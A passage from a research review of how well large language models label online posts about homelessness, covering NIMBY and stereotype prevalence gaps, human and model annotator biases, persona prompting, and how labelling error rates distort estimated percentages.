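The harmful generalisations that GPT-4 missed were also left unlabelled in the training data for Flan-T5, the smaller model that labelled the full collection. This had little visible effect on Flan-T5's performance. Its recall for harmful generalisation was 0.51 and its F1 was 0.55, about the same as among the six people. One likely reason is that roughly two-fifths of its training data came from experts working without GPT-4.

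Researchers can't avoid this problem by using a ready-made tool. Ranjit and colleagues tried Perspective, which rated most of the harmful generalisations as fairly harmless. They also tried a sentiment classifier and write that it scored tweets with and without harmful generalisations similarly. They cite a t-test with a p-value below 0.001 as evidence, but such a low value indicates that the average scores differ. The scores may still overlap too much to be useful, but a t-test doesn't measure overlap.

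Flan-T5's NIMBY labels were much weaker, with an F1 of 0.26 on 1,280 tweets. Ranjit and colleagues relied on these labels to find that tweets comparing homeless people with immigrants were especially likely to have the NIMBY label. In one of their examples, the writer objects to busloads of immigrants arriving at hotels six blocks away and asks why homeless veterans aren't getting the help. The writer wants to keep out immigrants, so it is wrong to count the tweet as opposition to homeless people.

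### Ten cities and 16 labels

For *Combating Homelessness Stigma with LLMs* (2025), Karr, Herbst and colleagues collected texts dated 2015 to 2025 from Reddit, X, news articles and city council meetings. The texts are about ten American cities, five similar to South Bend, Indiana, and five larger ones similar to San Francisco. The search terms included "homeless" and "beggar" but also "affordable housing" and "housing crisis", so some of the texts are about housing in general. The researchers revised the paper in 2026 and retitled it *Not in My Backyard*.

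The codebook has 16 labels: the nine frames from OATH-Frames and seven new ones. Six of the new labels describe the kind of statement, such as a genuine question, a rhetorical question, or a fact or claim. The seventh is for racism, which local partners wanted to track separately.

Three annotators labelled 1,698 of the texts, up to 50 for each combination of city and source. They were graduate researchers and non-profit staff who knew homelessness policy, and staff from two South Bend non-profits trained them. A text got a label if at least two of the three chose it, and the annotators didn't discuss their disagreements. Software had already replaced the names of people, places and organisations with placeholders. This protects privacy, but it makes the NIMBY label harder to judge, since it depends on whether a proposed shelter is in the writer's own area.

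Six models, all from 2025 or earlier, then labelled the same texts, both with a zero-shot prompt and with five labelled examples. Three were large commercial models, and three were small open models that can run on a researcher's own computer. The table gives each model's macro-F1 and its prevalence gaps for four labels, combined across both kinds of prompt and all four sources.

| Model | Macro-F1 | NIMBY | Harmful generalisation | Deserving or undeserving | Fact or claim |
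|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.43 | +4.8 | +9.8 | +12.0 | −1.2 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.43 | +4.0 | +9.8 | +17.8 | −7.6 |
| Grok-4 | 0.32 | +2.4 | 0 | +2.6 | −34.3 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.30 | +27.4 | +27.2 | +20.1 | −23.2 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.20 | +15.9 | +20.1 | +20.5 | −55.1 |
| Phi-4 Mini | 0.19 | +14.4 | 0 | +4.5 | −61.9 |
| Average | 0.31 | +11.5 | +11.1 | +12.9 | −30.5 |
| *Share in the reference labels* | | *2.5%* | *6.9%* | *1.4%* | *83.4%* |

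These macro-F1 scores are much lower than those in the first version of the paper. Zero-shot GPT-4.1's score on Reddit fell from 0.75 in the first version to 0.51 in the revision. The model's labels don't seem to have changed, because the first version's F1 scores for individual labels already average 0.51. The higher score probably also reflects how well the model recognised when a label did not apply, which is easy when most labels are rare.

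### Five times too much opposition

In the reference labels, 42 of the 1,698 texts (2.5%) were NIMBY. The models' average rate was 11.5 points higher, at 14%, so the average model labelled about 238 texts as NIMBY. Even if those included all 42 reference cases, the other 196 or so were wrong by the annotators' standard, which is at least four out of five of the model's NIMBY labels.

The gap averaged 19.2 points for the three small models and 3.7 for the three commercial models. Qwen labelled almost 30% of the texts NIMBY. The published 95% confidence interval for the average gap across all six models, 10.6 to 12.6 points, allows for chance in which texts the researchers sampled, but a different choice of six models could easily have moved the average outside that range.

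An excess of 4 points is still a lot for a rare label. GPT-4.1 labelled about 6.5% of the texts (roughly 110) NIMBY, so at least 60% of those labels were false positives. The excess was proportionally even larger for statements about who deserves help, which the annotators found in 1.4% of the texts and the average model in about 14%.

The models identified too few factual claims. The annotators found a fact or claim in 83% of the texts, while the average model found one in only 53%. The gap was widest on X and in council meetings and small on Reddit and in the news. The annotators also agreed with each other least on council meetings, because speakers mix procedure, opinion and fact in the same few sentences. In the zero-shot test, all six models agreed on this label for only about 2% of the texts. A researcher who relied on the weaker models would conclude that people discussing homelessness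 offer few facts and a lot of hostility, when the annotators found nearly the opposite.

### Housing words and question marks

To find out what caused the errors, Karr and colleagues took the 117 texts that at least three of the six models had wrongly labelled NIMBY in the zero-shot test. They compared these with 672 texts that no model had labelled NIMBY and with the 42 genuine NIMBY texts.

| Share of texts containing | Wrongly labelled NIMBY | Correctly left unlabelled | Genuine NIMBY |
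|---|---|---|---|
| A question mark | 32.5% | 9.7% | 31.0% |
| Words about housing or homelessness | 89.7% | 72.2% | 92.9% |
| Words about nearness or locality | 9.4% | 3.9% | 21.4% |
| Verbs of opposition | 8.5% | 4.0% | 16.7% |
| A phrase such as "affordable housing" | 11.1% | 16.8% | 11.9% |

The researchers conclude that the models label a text NIMBY when it discusses housing or asks a question, whether or not the writer opposes anything. An invented example is "Does anyone know when the flats on Mill Street open? My sister's been homeless since March." The post asks a question about housing, but the writer plainly wants the building to open.

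The evidence for this explanation is suggestive. Question marks and housing words are about as common in genuine NIMBY texts as in the false alarms, so they are reasonable clues, and the models' mistake would be to rely on them alone. The best sign that they did is that opposition verbs are rarer in the false alarms, but they appear in about 10 of the 117 false alarms and 7 of the 42 genuine cases, a difference small enough to be chance. Phrases like "affordable housing" were also rarer in the false alarms than in the texts that no model labelled NIMBY, which counts against the idea that housing words prompt the models to use the label.

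The source of the texts may also explain part of the pattern. Questions are common on Reddit, and 30 of the 42 genuine cases came from there. If most of the false alarms also came from Reddit, they would contain more question marks than news articles and council minutes regardless of how the models classify text. Comparing Reddit posts only with other Reddit posts would test this explanation.

Karr and colleagues removed question marks and housing words from the texts but didn't have the six LLMs label the edited versions, which would have been a direct test. Instead, they used a simple statistical model that predicts from word counts which texts the LLMs will get wrong. Removing housing words lowered this model's score for 74% of the texts that contained them, while removing question marks had no effect. Word-count methods normally ignore punctuation, so the second result may have been inevitable.

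People also sometimes apply the NIMBY label on little evidence. In one tweet from OATH-Frames, the writer asks whether the national news exaggerates homelessness and crime in a beautiful city. GPT-4 and the expert both labelled it a media portrayal, but the expert also labelled it NIMBY.

### How many votes make a NIMBY post

Karr and colleagues' annotators also rarely agreed on which texts to label NIMBY. All three chose the label for only 4 texts, two chose it for another 38, and one chose it for 135 more. When one annotator labelled a text NIMBY, each of the other two agreed, on average, 22% of the time.

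The share of texts labelled NIMBY depends heavily on the voting rule. It is 0.2% if all three annotators must agree, 2.5% if two must, and 10.4% if one is enough. Individual annotators labelled 4.4% of the texts NIMBY on average, a prevalence gap of +1.9 points relative to their own majority vote.

Each model also labelled the posts alone, so the average annotator is arguably a fairer comparison than the majority vote. Readers can recalculate the gaps from the published vote counts.

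| NIMBY gap compared with | Majority vote (2.5%) | Average annotator (4.4%) | At least one vote (10.4%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +4.8 | +2.9 | −3.2 |
| GPT-4.1 | +4.0 | +2.1 | −4.0 |
| Grok-4 | +2.4 | +0.5 | −5.6 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | +27.4 | +25.5 | +19.4 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | +15.9 | +14.0 | +7.9 |
| Phi-4 Mini | +14.4 | +12.5 | +6.4 |
| Average | +11.5 | +9.6 | +3.5 |

The three small models overuse the label by any of these standards. For the commercial models, about half or more of the excess disappears when they are compared with an average annotator, and under the most lenient rule they underuse the label. Karr and colleagues found the same reversal on Reddit when they combined the six models by majority vote. The gap was +10.9 points under the two-vote rule and −5.3 points under the one-vote rule.

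Neither rule is obviously right, because requiring two votes guards against one person's odd reading, while accepting one keeps texts in which only someone who follows the local shelter dispute would recognise the opposition. It would help to know how many of the 117 false alarms were among the 135 texts with a single human vote. If most were, the models' labels usually matched one annotator over the other two, which is a much less serious error than finding opposition where no annotator did.

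The excess for harmful generalisation is better supported under this test. An average annotator applied the label to 9.9% of the texts, while GPT-4.1 and Gemini applied it to nearly 17%, about 7 points more. The evidence that the best models exaggerate is therefore stronger for stereotypes than for opposition to shelters (NIMBY), the category in the paper's title. For factual claims, the lenient rule makes the shortfall larger in all four sources.

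### Attempts to close the gap

Karr and colleagues also tried several remedies, the first of which was to require more of the six models to agree. Readers can estimate how many labels were right under each rule from the published gaps and F1 scores.

| Rule for labelling a text NIMBY | Texts labelled NIMBY | Correct | Genuine cases missed | Gap, in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At least three of six models, zero-shot | 144 | 27 | 19 | +5.7 |
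| The paper's two-thirds rule, zero-shot | 14 | 7 | 39 | −1.9 |
| At least three of six models, few-shot | 89 | 23 | 19 | +2.8 |

The two-thirds rule brings the gap closest to zero, and the researchers present it as a way to reduce the inflation. But it misses 39 of the 46 genuine cases in that test. The total looks about right only because the models rarely apply the label under this rule.

The results when two-thirds of the models must agree are also identical to those when five-sixths must, and the results for one model are identical to those for two. A rounding error would explain both matches. If the software stores two-thirds as 0.667, four models out of six fall just short of it, so the "two-thirds" row would actually require five. The paper also reports a gap of +21 points for texts that any one model labelled NIMBY. That figure is certainly wrong, because the paper elsewhere counts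 988 such texts as false alarms, which implies a gap of nearly 60 points.

Adding labelled examples to the prompt halved the NIMBY gap and reduced the shortfall in factual claims from 20.7 points to 7.1, but it increased the gap for harmful generalisation from 4.3 points to 6.8. This may be because three of the five Reddit examples contain a harmful generalisation, compared with 7% of the reference texts, which could have made the models more likely to apply that label.

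The most revealing test changed only the wording of Qwen's prompt. Qwen labelled 40.0% of the texts NIMBY with the original zero-shot prompt. Shuffling the order of the definitions within each group reduced this to 12.7%, while instead deleting the opening line that tells the model to act as an expert gave 42.4%. Both new prompts asked about one label at a time, unlike the original, but that can't explain the drop, because only the shuffled prompt produced it. The researchers tried just one shuffle on one small model, so the size of the effect could be due to chance. Still, an attitude to homeless people or their neighbours shouldn't depend on the order of the definitions, so prejudice is unlikely to be the cause of most of Qwen's excess NIMBY labels.

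Further training also closed the gap, but with the same drawback as the voting rule. The researchers had GPT-4.1 label about 48,000 more texts, trained smaller models on those labels, and used half of the reference texts to tune how readily some of these models applied each label. RoBERTa's NIMBY gap fell to zero, but its macro-F1 was only 0.18. The gap also fell to zero for ModernBERT, a newer model of the same type, and its macro-F1 was 0.35, up from 0.25 when it was trained only on human labels.

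Ranjit and colleagues trained a model on tweets. When Karr and colleagues ran it on their own texts, its gap was only +1.8 points. It labelled 72 texts NIMBY, 10 of them correctly, and missed 32 genuine cases. Over the nine frames the two studies share, its macro-F1 was 0.42, the same as GPT-4.1's with examples. The model had learned the frames from experts and is much smaller than GPT-4.1, a commercial model, but both did badly on NIMBY.

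### Whose hostility?

A model that labels too many posts NIMBY exaggerates how hostile residents are to shelters and their users. This error differs from prejudice against homeless people, which would make a model more likely to label contemptuous posts harmless and so make the prevalence gap for hostile labels negative. False NIMBY labels misrepresent the people who write the posts, but they also harm homeless people if a city abandons a shelter because of opposition that doesn't exist.

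The results don't clearly show a bias about residents either, because the models also overused labels unrelated to hostility. The average gap was +18.1 points for observations, +14.8 for criticism of government and +11.1 for media portrayals. GPT-4.1, Gemini and Qwen assigned more labels overall than the annotators did. Grok and Phi-4 assigned fewer, which may partly explain why Grok's NIMBY gap is so small. A researcher could isolate a bias about shelters by replacing the shelter in each text with a fire station and checking whether the models still detect as much opposition.

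The two studies' results also differ on harmful generalisation. GPT-4 missed half of the cases in tweets, while GPT-4.1 applied the label to more than twice as many texts as the annotators did. The studies used different models, texts, annotators and definitions. Ranjit and colleagues' prompt explains harmful generalisation in well over a hundred words, including how to treat metaphors and threats. Karr and colleagues' prompt defines it only as "Negative stereotypes about PEH" (people experiencing homelessness), so the model has to decide whether a complaint about one homeless man counts. These two studies are not a good basis for saying that LLMs in general overstate or understate contempt for homeless people.

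Even a perfect count of NIMBY posts would be a poor measure of local opinion, because neither codebook has a label for people who welcome a shelter. *Participation and Representation in Local Government Speech* (2026) measures both sides of the related debate over land use and development. Of the public comments at council meetings that took a strong position, 24,516 were for development and 13,145 were against, so counting only opponents would have missed the majority. According to the study, these figures probably overstate residents' support, because the "public" speakers include developers and their representatives.

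### Plans in South Bend

Karr and colleagues' project began with a public backlash over where to put a new homeless shelter in South Bend. Two local non-profits, Motels4Now and Broadway Christian Parish, helped to design the labels, and some of their staff have experienced housing instability. They are preparing live dashboards that would show how people talk about homelessness, along with a campaign against NIMBY attitudes. Because these are still plans, there is no evidence yet of how the labels affect decisions. The partners pointed out that inflated NIMBY figures could make the community seem opposed when people are actually speaking up for services.

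GPT-4.1 labelled the full collection of about 50,000 texts and applied the NIMBY label to 8.6% of them. That rate can't be compared directly with the 2.5% in the reference sample, because Reddit, where NIMBY posts are more common, makes up a much larger part of the full collection. Among the Reddit posts in the reference sample, GPT-4.1 applied the label to 10.4%, twice the annotators' 5.2%.

The first version of the paper used these labels to argue that where people generalise about homeless people, they are less accepting of solutions. The correlation between the two labels is very strong, at −0.87, but it compares 38 combinations of city and source, not individual people. News articles and council meetings contain more discussion of solutions, and social media contains more stereotypes. That difference alone could produce the correlation, even if prejudice had no effect on anyone's support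 for a shelter. The revision treats the results for the full collection as exploratory and warns against reading the percentages as true rates.

Karr and colleagues recommend using the dashboards to watch for changes in direction, such as a rise in one label after a council vote, and not using the labels to enforce rules automatically. People would check about 200 texts in each review, at least every three months if the results are public, and again whenever the model, prompt or categories change. The partners would also set a maximum prevalence gap that a model must stay within before they base a public campaign on its labels.

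Reviewing 200 texts is enough to identify a bad model, but not to measure a decent one precisely. If 5% of the texts are NIMBY, the sample would include about ten of them, and the estimated rate would have a margin of error of about 3 percentage points either way. Qwen's excess would be obvious, but GPT-4.1's excess of 4 points would amount to eight extra texts, which is close to the smallest difference a review of that size can distinguish from chance. The two-thirds rule, which missed 39 of 46 genuine cases, would also have passed a cap on the gap alone, so the reviewers would need to report how many NIMBY posts the model missed and how many it wrongly flagged.

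## Comparisons of human and model annotators

LLMs that label posts usually replace crowd workers, research assistants or moderators, who have biases too. Models have outperformed crowd workers on some tasks, but whether they are less biased depends on whose judgement counts as correct. No published study seems to have compared human and model labels for posts about poverty using poor people's own judgement as the standard.

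### The case for models

*ChatGPT Outperforms Crowd-Workers for Text-Annotation Tasks* (Gilardi, Alizadeh and Kubli, 2023) compared ChatGPT, then running on GPT-3.5 Turbo, with workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website that pays people for small tasks. Both received the same instructions for labelling 6,183 tweets and news articles. ChatGPT was about 25 percentage points more accurate on average. Each of its labels cost less than a third of a cent, about a thirtieth of the price of a worker's label.

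The researchers counted a label as accurate if it matched the labels of trained political science students, and they scored only texts on which two students agreed. This leaves out the disputed texts, where bias would probably matter most. The tasks were also fairly neutral, such as finding a text's topic or its position on an American internet law, and none involved judging whether a post was hateful.

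ChatGPT was also consistent. Two runs gave the same label to 91% of texts, or 97% when the output was set to be less random, while two students agreed on 79% and two crowd workers on 56%. But two runs of one model are not independent, so they could agree on wrong labels, for example by misreading every joke about homelessness in the same way.

*Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?* (2026) compares human and LLM labels as training data for small classifiers that recognise hate speech on TikTok. Classifiers trained on 3,800 labels from a GPT model performed as well as those trained on 3,800 human labels, or slightly better. Training on 24,774 GPT labels, which cost a tenth as much as the 3,800 human labels, raised macro-F1 by between 0.024 and 0.045 over training on human labels for three of the four types of classifier. These averages don't show whether the classifiers' errors were spread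 evenly across different groups.

*From Fallback to Frontline* (Amin, Tian and colleagues, 2026) makes the most ambitious argument for models, claiming that a model can estimate a group's opinion better than a few of its members can. In the main test, at least 50 people from a group said whether they personally found each of 120 online comments toxic. Models and other people then estimated what percentage of women, men or non-binary people would find each comment toxic. One estimate from a GPT model was more accurate than one person's estimate. For women, it was about as accurate as the average of three to five women's direct answers.

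A biased model can estimate a group's opinion more accurately than a single member of that group. Suppose 60% of women find a comment toxic. One woman's answer counts as either 100% or 0%, so it misses the true figure by 40 or 60 points, and the average squared error is 0.6 × 0.4² + 0.4 × 0.6² = 0.24. A model that always estimates 75% is biased, but its squared error is 0.15² = 0.0225. Averaging several women's answers divides the 0.24 by the number of women, so it would take 11 of them to beat the model.

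The real models did worse than this hypothetical one. When opinion is split 60 to 40, the average of four women's answers is typically off by nearly 25 percentage points, so a model can match it without being very accurate. Amin and colleagues also found that models could do worse when they reasoned before answering, because they began applying a rule about toxicity instead of estimating opinions. They expect human annotators to remain essential for rare groups, for people who belong to several groups at once, and wherever taking part matters in itself, all of which could apply to homeless people.

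Other recent evidence is less favourable to models. *Two Wrongs, No Right* (2026) compared three models on six tasks and found that some avoided harmful labels while others overused them. All the models that labelled political positions rated strong ones as closer to neutral than they were. This could make a dispute over a shelter look calmer than it is, whereas too many NIMBY labels make it look angrier. A favourable comparison with people for one model on one task is therefore weak evidence about other models or tasks.

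### Human prejudice in the labels

Human labels are not a neutral standard either. In *Annotators with Attitudes* (Sap, Swayamdipta and colleagues, 2021), 641 Americans rated 15 posts and then answered questions about their beliefs. Five posts were anti-Black, five were in African American English and five contained swear words. People who scored higher on a standard questionnaire about racist beliefs rated the anti-Black posts as less racist (r = −0.57), so their scores statistically account for about a third of the variation in these ratings.

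The annotators' race affected their ratings much less than racist beliefs did. Black annotators gave the anti-Black posts an average offensiveness rating of 3.85 out of 5, compared with 3.59 for White annotators. Recruiting a racially mixed group of annotators would therefore not remove the effect of racist beliefs.

The first study used only 15 posts, but a second, with 173 people and 571 posts, found the same link. People with stronger racist beliefs were also more likely to rate African American English as toxic, so as annotators they could miss attacks on Black people and flag Black people's ordinary speech. Perspective's scores for anti-Black posts were closer to the ratings of people with stronger racist beliefs.

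A similar study could test for aporophobia. Annotators could say whether they think laziness causes poverty, a question Marquis and colleagues asked people in Switzerland, and then label posts about poor people.

### Models that imitate particular annotators

*Human and LLM Biases in Hate Speech Annotations* (Giorgi, Cima and colleagues, 2025) is the most detailed comparison of human and model biases. It uses a public collection of 135,556 labels that 8,472 Mechanical Turk workers gave to 39,565 posts from Twitter, Reddit and YouTube. The workers labelled each post as hate, not hate or "maybe", and most reported their age, gender, race, religion, sexuality, education, income and politics.

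The researchers compared how annotators with and without a given trait labeled posts aimed at one type of target. They did this for 1,950 combinations of trait and target, using two measures. *Intensity* measures how one-sided the disagreements are, from −1 (annotators with the trait always see less hate) to +1 (they always see more). *Prevalence* is the share of comparisons in which the labels differ.

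| Invented data: 200 comparisons | Older annotators | Religious annotators |
|---|---|---|
| Same label as other annotators | 150 | 150 |
| See more hate than other annotators | 40 | 25 |
| See less hate than other annotators | 10 | 25 |
| Intensity | (40 − 10) ÷ 50 = +0.6 | (25 − 25) ÷ 50 = 0 |
| Prevalence | 50 ÷ 200 = 0.25 | 50 ÷ 200 = 0.25 |

The two invented groups disagree with other annotators equally often, but only the older annotators tend to differ in one direction. Neither the frequency nor the direction of disagreement shows who is right. If members of a targeted group see more hate than everyone else, they may be noticing something that others miss.

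Among the real annotators, 900 of the 1,950 combinations (46%) showed a statistically significant difference. Younger people tended to see less hate than others, and older people more. Annotators saw more hate against their own group for 10 of the 29 traits tested and less for 6, and most of the differences were mild.

Giorgi and colleagues then used *persona prompting* on four small open models, which means they told each model to answer as a person with given demographic traits.

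| Model | Accuracy without a persona | Agreement between labels with and without a persona (kappa) |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 0.59 | 0.88 |
| Phi-3 mini | 0.57 | 0.79 |
| Solar 10.7B | 0.66 | 0.72 |
| Starling 7B | 0.75 | 0.91 |

The researchers measured this agreement only on posts that had divided the human annotators, where a persona was most likely to change the label. Even on these posts, the labels changed little. They chose Solar for the main experiment because personas affected it most. For every human label, they gave Solar the traits of the person who had assigned it and had Solar label the same post.

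Solar's labels differed significantly in only 65 of the 1,950 combinations (3%). In the 36 combinations where both Solar and the human annotators showed a significant bias, the intensity of their biases was also uncorrelated (−0.105). The correlations for the other three models were between −0.137 and 0.108. With only 36 combinations, the data rule out a strong positive correlation but not a weak one.

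Some of the differences between Solar's personas look like caricatures. With a Christian persona, Solar labelled much less hate against bisexual people than with other personas (an intensity of −0.84). With a bisexual persona, it labelled much more hate against men (0.91). The frequency of disagreement was more realistic, and Solar's prevalence scores correlated with those of human annotators at 0.491.

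Giorgi and colleagues conclude that personas produce fewer biases than people do, but their definition of bias only compares personas with one another. A model that ignored the persona and mislabelled every post about migrants would show no bias under this definition, so the small number of differences between personas is not evidence that Solar was fair to the groups under attack.

The results also provide no direct evidence about aporophobia. The data include the annotators' income, but the possible targets of hate are groups defined by age, disability, gender, origin, race, religion and sexuality. The prompt given to Solar defined hate speech as hostility based on "innate characteristics", which would exclude most contempt for poor people. The target group closest to poor people is migrant workers, and human annotators tended to underrate hate against them.

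### Which stereotypes count as harmful

*StereoTales* (Le Jeune, Duchesne and colleagues, 2026) covers income and housing, but it compares human and model judgements of stereotypes rather than of posts. The researchers had 23 models write more than 650,000 short stories in ten languages. Each prompt fixed one trait of the main character, such as a low income, and left the model to invent the rest. The researchers found 1,580 associations between traits that appeared together unusually often. A panel of 247 people in the United Kingdom and the same 23 models then rated, from 1 to 5, how far they agreed that each association reinforced a harmful stereotype.

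Le Jeune and colleagues found several associations that directly concern poverty. In 15 of the 23 models, unemployed characters were homeless 3.7 times as often as characters in general. The human panel gave this association an average harm rating of 4.1. It gave 4.6 to the link between low income and illiteracy, which appeared in three models.

On a five-point scale, the models' harm ratings averaged 0.11 points lower than people's, and the two sets of ratings had a correlation of 0.62. Models rated associations involving income, education, employment and six other attributes significantly lower than people did, by 0.13 to 0.31 points. They rated associations involving gender 0.12 points higher. Le Jeune and colleagues think that safety training has concentrated on gender and neglected class. These differences fit that explanation, and the pattern held across models from different companies,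 but the differences are small and would matter most for borderline cases.

When the researchers reduced the ratings to "harmful" or "benign", the average model agreed with people on 77% of associations. People considered about 15% of the associations harmful, so a model that labelled everything benign would have agreed with them on about 85%, as often as the best models did. GPT-5 Nano agreed with people on 61%, so it must have labelled at least a fifth of all the associations harmful when people did not. A model can therefore wrongly label many associations harmful and still underrate harm to poor people on average.

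### Hate speech in Bangla

Most of these comparisons use English. *Are LLMs Ready to Replace Bangla Annotators?* (Hasan, Hasan and Sarkar, 2026) tested 17 models from 2025 or earlier on 5,000 comments in Bangla from X, Facebook and YouTube. Three graduate students had labelled the comments by majority vote, using five labels for kinds of hateful content and one for non-hateful comments. The researchers also told each model to answer as a particular kind of annotator, such as "female" or "not female". They counted how often the label changed with the identity, which they call *mismatch*.

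GPT-3.5 Turbo changed 21.7% of its labels between "female" and "not female", and 31.5% between "journalist" and "not journalist". Qwen 2.5 7B changed only 0.9% between "female" and "not female". Stable labels can still be wrong, since Mistral 7B was equally stable on that test but had an F1 of only about 0.24. Many models also chose the wrong label while giving explanations that closely resembled the students', so a convincing explanation is poor evidence that the label is correct.

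Hasan and colleagues conclude that none of the models is a "human-like" annotator. For labelling, they required an F1 and a kappa of at least 0.85, a standard that the people who labelled DRAX, with a kappa of 0.57, would have failed. Several models had a kappa of about 0.75 but an F1 near 0.44, probably because they confused overlapping labels such as "offensive" and "harmful". Scores rose when the researchers shortened the list of labels, and removing "offensive" helped most.

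The results are a good reason to test a model in Bangla before relying on it in that language. They don't show how much of the difficulty comes from the language, because the models did not label equivalent comments in English.

### Majority votes and minority judgements

Annotators often disagree about contested posts, and researchers disagree about how to use their labels. A majority vote gives each post a single label, which is useful because a moderator must either remove a post or leave it up, and F1 requires one reference label per post. Voting also filters out careless labels, which are a concern when two crowd workers agree on only 56% of texts.

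Under majority voting, a small group of annotators can be outvoted nearly every time. Suppose 5% of annotators have been homeless, and only they recognise a certain kind of contempt. If three randomly chosen annotators label each post, at least two will recognise the contempt in only about 0.7% of the posts that contain it. The choice of rule for combining labels can also change a study's main result, as it did for the NIMBY label in *Not in My Backyard*.

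Averages can hide disagreement. Occhipinti, Piergentili and Guerini (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Demographic*, give the example of a Reddit comment that four men and four women rated for offensiveness on a five-point scale. All the men chose the second or third point. Two women chose the lowest point, one the middle and one the highest. The two groups have the same average, but only the women's group includes someone who found the comment very offensive.

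Le Jeune and colleagues defend a more uniform panel, in which about 90% of raters were White and all lived in one country. They argue that groups with opposing views would produce polarised ratings that weaken the signal, though they accept that their panel may miss stereotypes that are harmful elsewhere. For class, researchers may need to know about this polarisation, as with SilverSpoon's richer and poorer annotators.

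A problem with keeping every label is that this includes labels from people with racist beliefs. Someone still has to decide whose judgement should count for a given purpose, and statistical methods cannot be used to make that choice. It is sensible to publish the individual labels, along with whatever the annotators agreed to reveal about themselves, because readers can calculate a majority from the individual labels but cannot reverse the calculation.

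### Persona prompting as a substitute

Recent studies give little support for telling a model to answer as a member of a group when actual members are hard to recruit. Occhipinti and colleagues tested 23 open models on tweets, Reddit comments and workplace emails, using 43,402 ratings from 971 people. They compared the probabilities each model gave to the five points of a scale with the ratings each group chose.

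Without a persona, the models matched White and college-educated annotators best. In models further trained to follow instructions, adding a persona had little effect on average, but it moved the models' answers closer to the real ratings of majority groups and further from those of minority groups. The shift away from minority groups' ratings was largest for offensiveness, and larger still when the persona combined two traits. The researchers suspect that the further training caused this imbalance, because the versions without it did not show the same pattern.

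When prompted to answer as a woman, Llama 70B gave "not offensive at all" a probability of 84% for the Reddit comment. Two of the four women who rated it had chosen that answer, but one had chosen "very offensive", to which the model gave almost no probability. Four women are too few to represent a group, so the finding depends on the average over thousands of texts.

Smaller models may barely respond to a persona. Draetta, Lo and colleagues, in *Testing LLMs' Sensitivity to Sociodemographics in Offensive Speech Detection* (2025), tested five such models on the posts from Sap and colleagues' second study. They scored each model against every annotator's own label rather than the majority label. Llama 3.1 8B, the best of the five, gave the same label in 97.5% of cases whether or not the prompt stated the annotator's gender, race and politics. Personas slightly improved three models' scores,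 but no gain was statistically significant after correction for multiple tests.

The models' larger problem was flagging harmless posts as offensive. Even with its best persona, Llama flagged about 42% of harmless posts that contained vulgar words, compared with 16% of other harmless posts. The persona occasionally introduced errors. One post called America "trash" for having too many immigrants, and every annotator found it offensive. Llama labelled it offensive without a persona, but with one it treated the post as a political opinion and labelled it harmless.

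Stereotypes are easier to see when models write longer texts. *The Prompt Makes the Person(a)* (2025) found that self-descriptions and other answers for marginalised groups tended to be less varied. Models switched to a language other than English in up to 10.5% of answers for Hispanic personas, compared with at most 0.8% for other racial groups.

These results contradict Amin and colleagues less than they seem to. Estimating what percentage of women would call a comment toxic is an easier task than reproducing the full range of women's answers. A researcher who can't recruit enough people may do better asking a model for that percentage than having it play a role, but only after checking some estimates against real answers.

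Nobody seems to have made that check for homeless people. Occhipinti, Draetta and their colleagues left income and housing out of their personas. Giorgi and colleagues included income but had no posts labelled as attacks on the poor. A model playing a homeless person might well draw on the same associations with unemployment and disability that appear in its stories.

### Labels from people who have been poor

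*ModelCitizens* (2025) is the closest existing example of how to involve affected people. Its 828 annotators, who included both members of eight identity groups and outsiders, rated how toxic posts were to those groups. The researchers chose groups that were well represented on Prolific, a website for recruiting study participants. None of the eight is defined by poverty, and people without a stable home or internet connection are probably hard to reach through Prolific.

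No published study seems to treat people who have been homeless as a separate group of annotators for posts about homelessness. The South Bend project's annotators may have included people who have been homeless, but the results don't separate the labels of non-profit staff from those of the graduate researchers. SilverSpoon's three poorer annotators judged invented dilemmas rather than posts.

A first attempt could use existing data. In Giorgi and colleagues' collection, 375 annotators reported an income below $10,000. At the average of 17 posts each, they supplied about 6,400 labels. Researchers could compare these annotators' labels with everyone else's on posts that mention poverty or homelessness. However, income is a rough guide to experience of poverty, since some of the 375 may be students from well-off families.

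A new study could be small. Following Amin and colleagues' design, 50 people who have been homeless would each label 120 posts, for 6,000 labels in total. At 30 seconds a label, each person would do one hour of paid work, or 50 hours across the group. Charities could help recruit and support the annotators, since reading contempt for people like oneself is harder than ordinary annotation. Other annotators and several models could then label the same posts, so that researchers could see whose labels come closest to those of the people the posts are about.

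## Statistical studies of what labelling errors do to research findings

People who use a model to label posts usually want a total rather than the individual labels. A council may want to know what percentage of posts oppose a shelter, and a researcher may want to know whether that percentage differs between cities or has risen since last year. Anyone who knows the model's false benign rate and false alarm rate can calculate how far off such findings will be. Researchers have also measured how often labelling errors change a study's conclusion, and statisticians have developed ways to correct for these errors.

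### From error rates to percentages

The posts that a model labels harmful are a mix of harmful posts that it caught and harmless posts that it wrongly flagged. Their share of all posts is

estimated rate = true rate × (1 − false benign rate) + (1 − true rate) × false alarm rate

In *Two Wrongs, No Right*, Varun Kotte had three small open models label 500 tweets, 43% of which were hateful according to the reference labels. One of the models, Zephyr, missed 68 of the hateful tweets (31.6%) and wrongly flagged 68 of the others (23.9%). Because these errors cancelled out, Zephyr also labelled 43.0% of the tweets hateful, even though more than a quarter of its labels were wrong.

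Mistral missed 5.1% of the hateful tweets and wrongly flagged 60.4% of the harmless ones. Hateful tweets made up 43% of the sample, but Mistral's labels put their share at 75.2% (0.43 × 0.949 + 0.57 × 0.604).

Zephyr succeeded only because about 43% of the tweets in the collection were hateful, the share at which its two kinds of error cancel out. If 5% were hateful, the same error rates would give an estimate of 26%. Harmful generalisations about homeless people make up far less than 43% of most collections, so a model that passed a check on Kotte's tweets could still greatly overcount them.

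Researchers can also rearrange the formula to recover the true rate:

true rate = (estimated rate − false alarm rate) ÷ (1 − false benign rate − false alarm rate)

For Mistral this gives (0.752 − 0.604) ÷ 0.345, or 43%. But this estimate is very sensitive to the error rates. If Mistral's measured false alarm rate were 5 points too high, the corrected figure would be 50%, and if it were 5 points too low, 33%. Kotte suggests that 50 to 100 labelled posts are enough to tell whether a model would change a study's conclusion. That is enough to show that Mistral would, but a sample of 100 tweets would leave a margin of error of about 13 points on its false alarm rate, far too wide for this correction.

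### Changes over time and differences between groups

Another version of the formula shows what happens to trends:

estimated rate = false alarm rate + true rate × (1 − false benign rate − false alarm rate)

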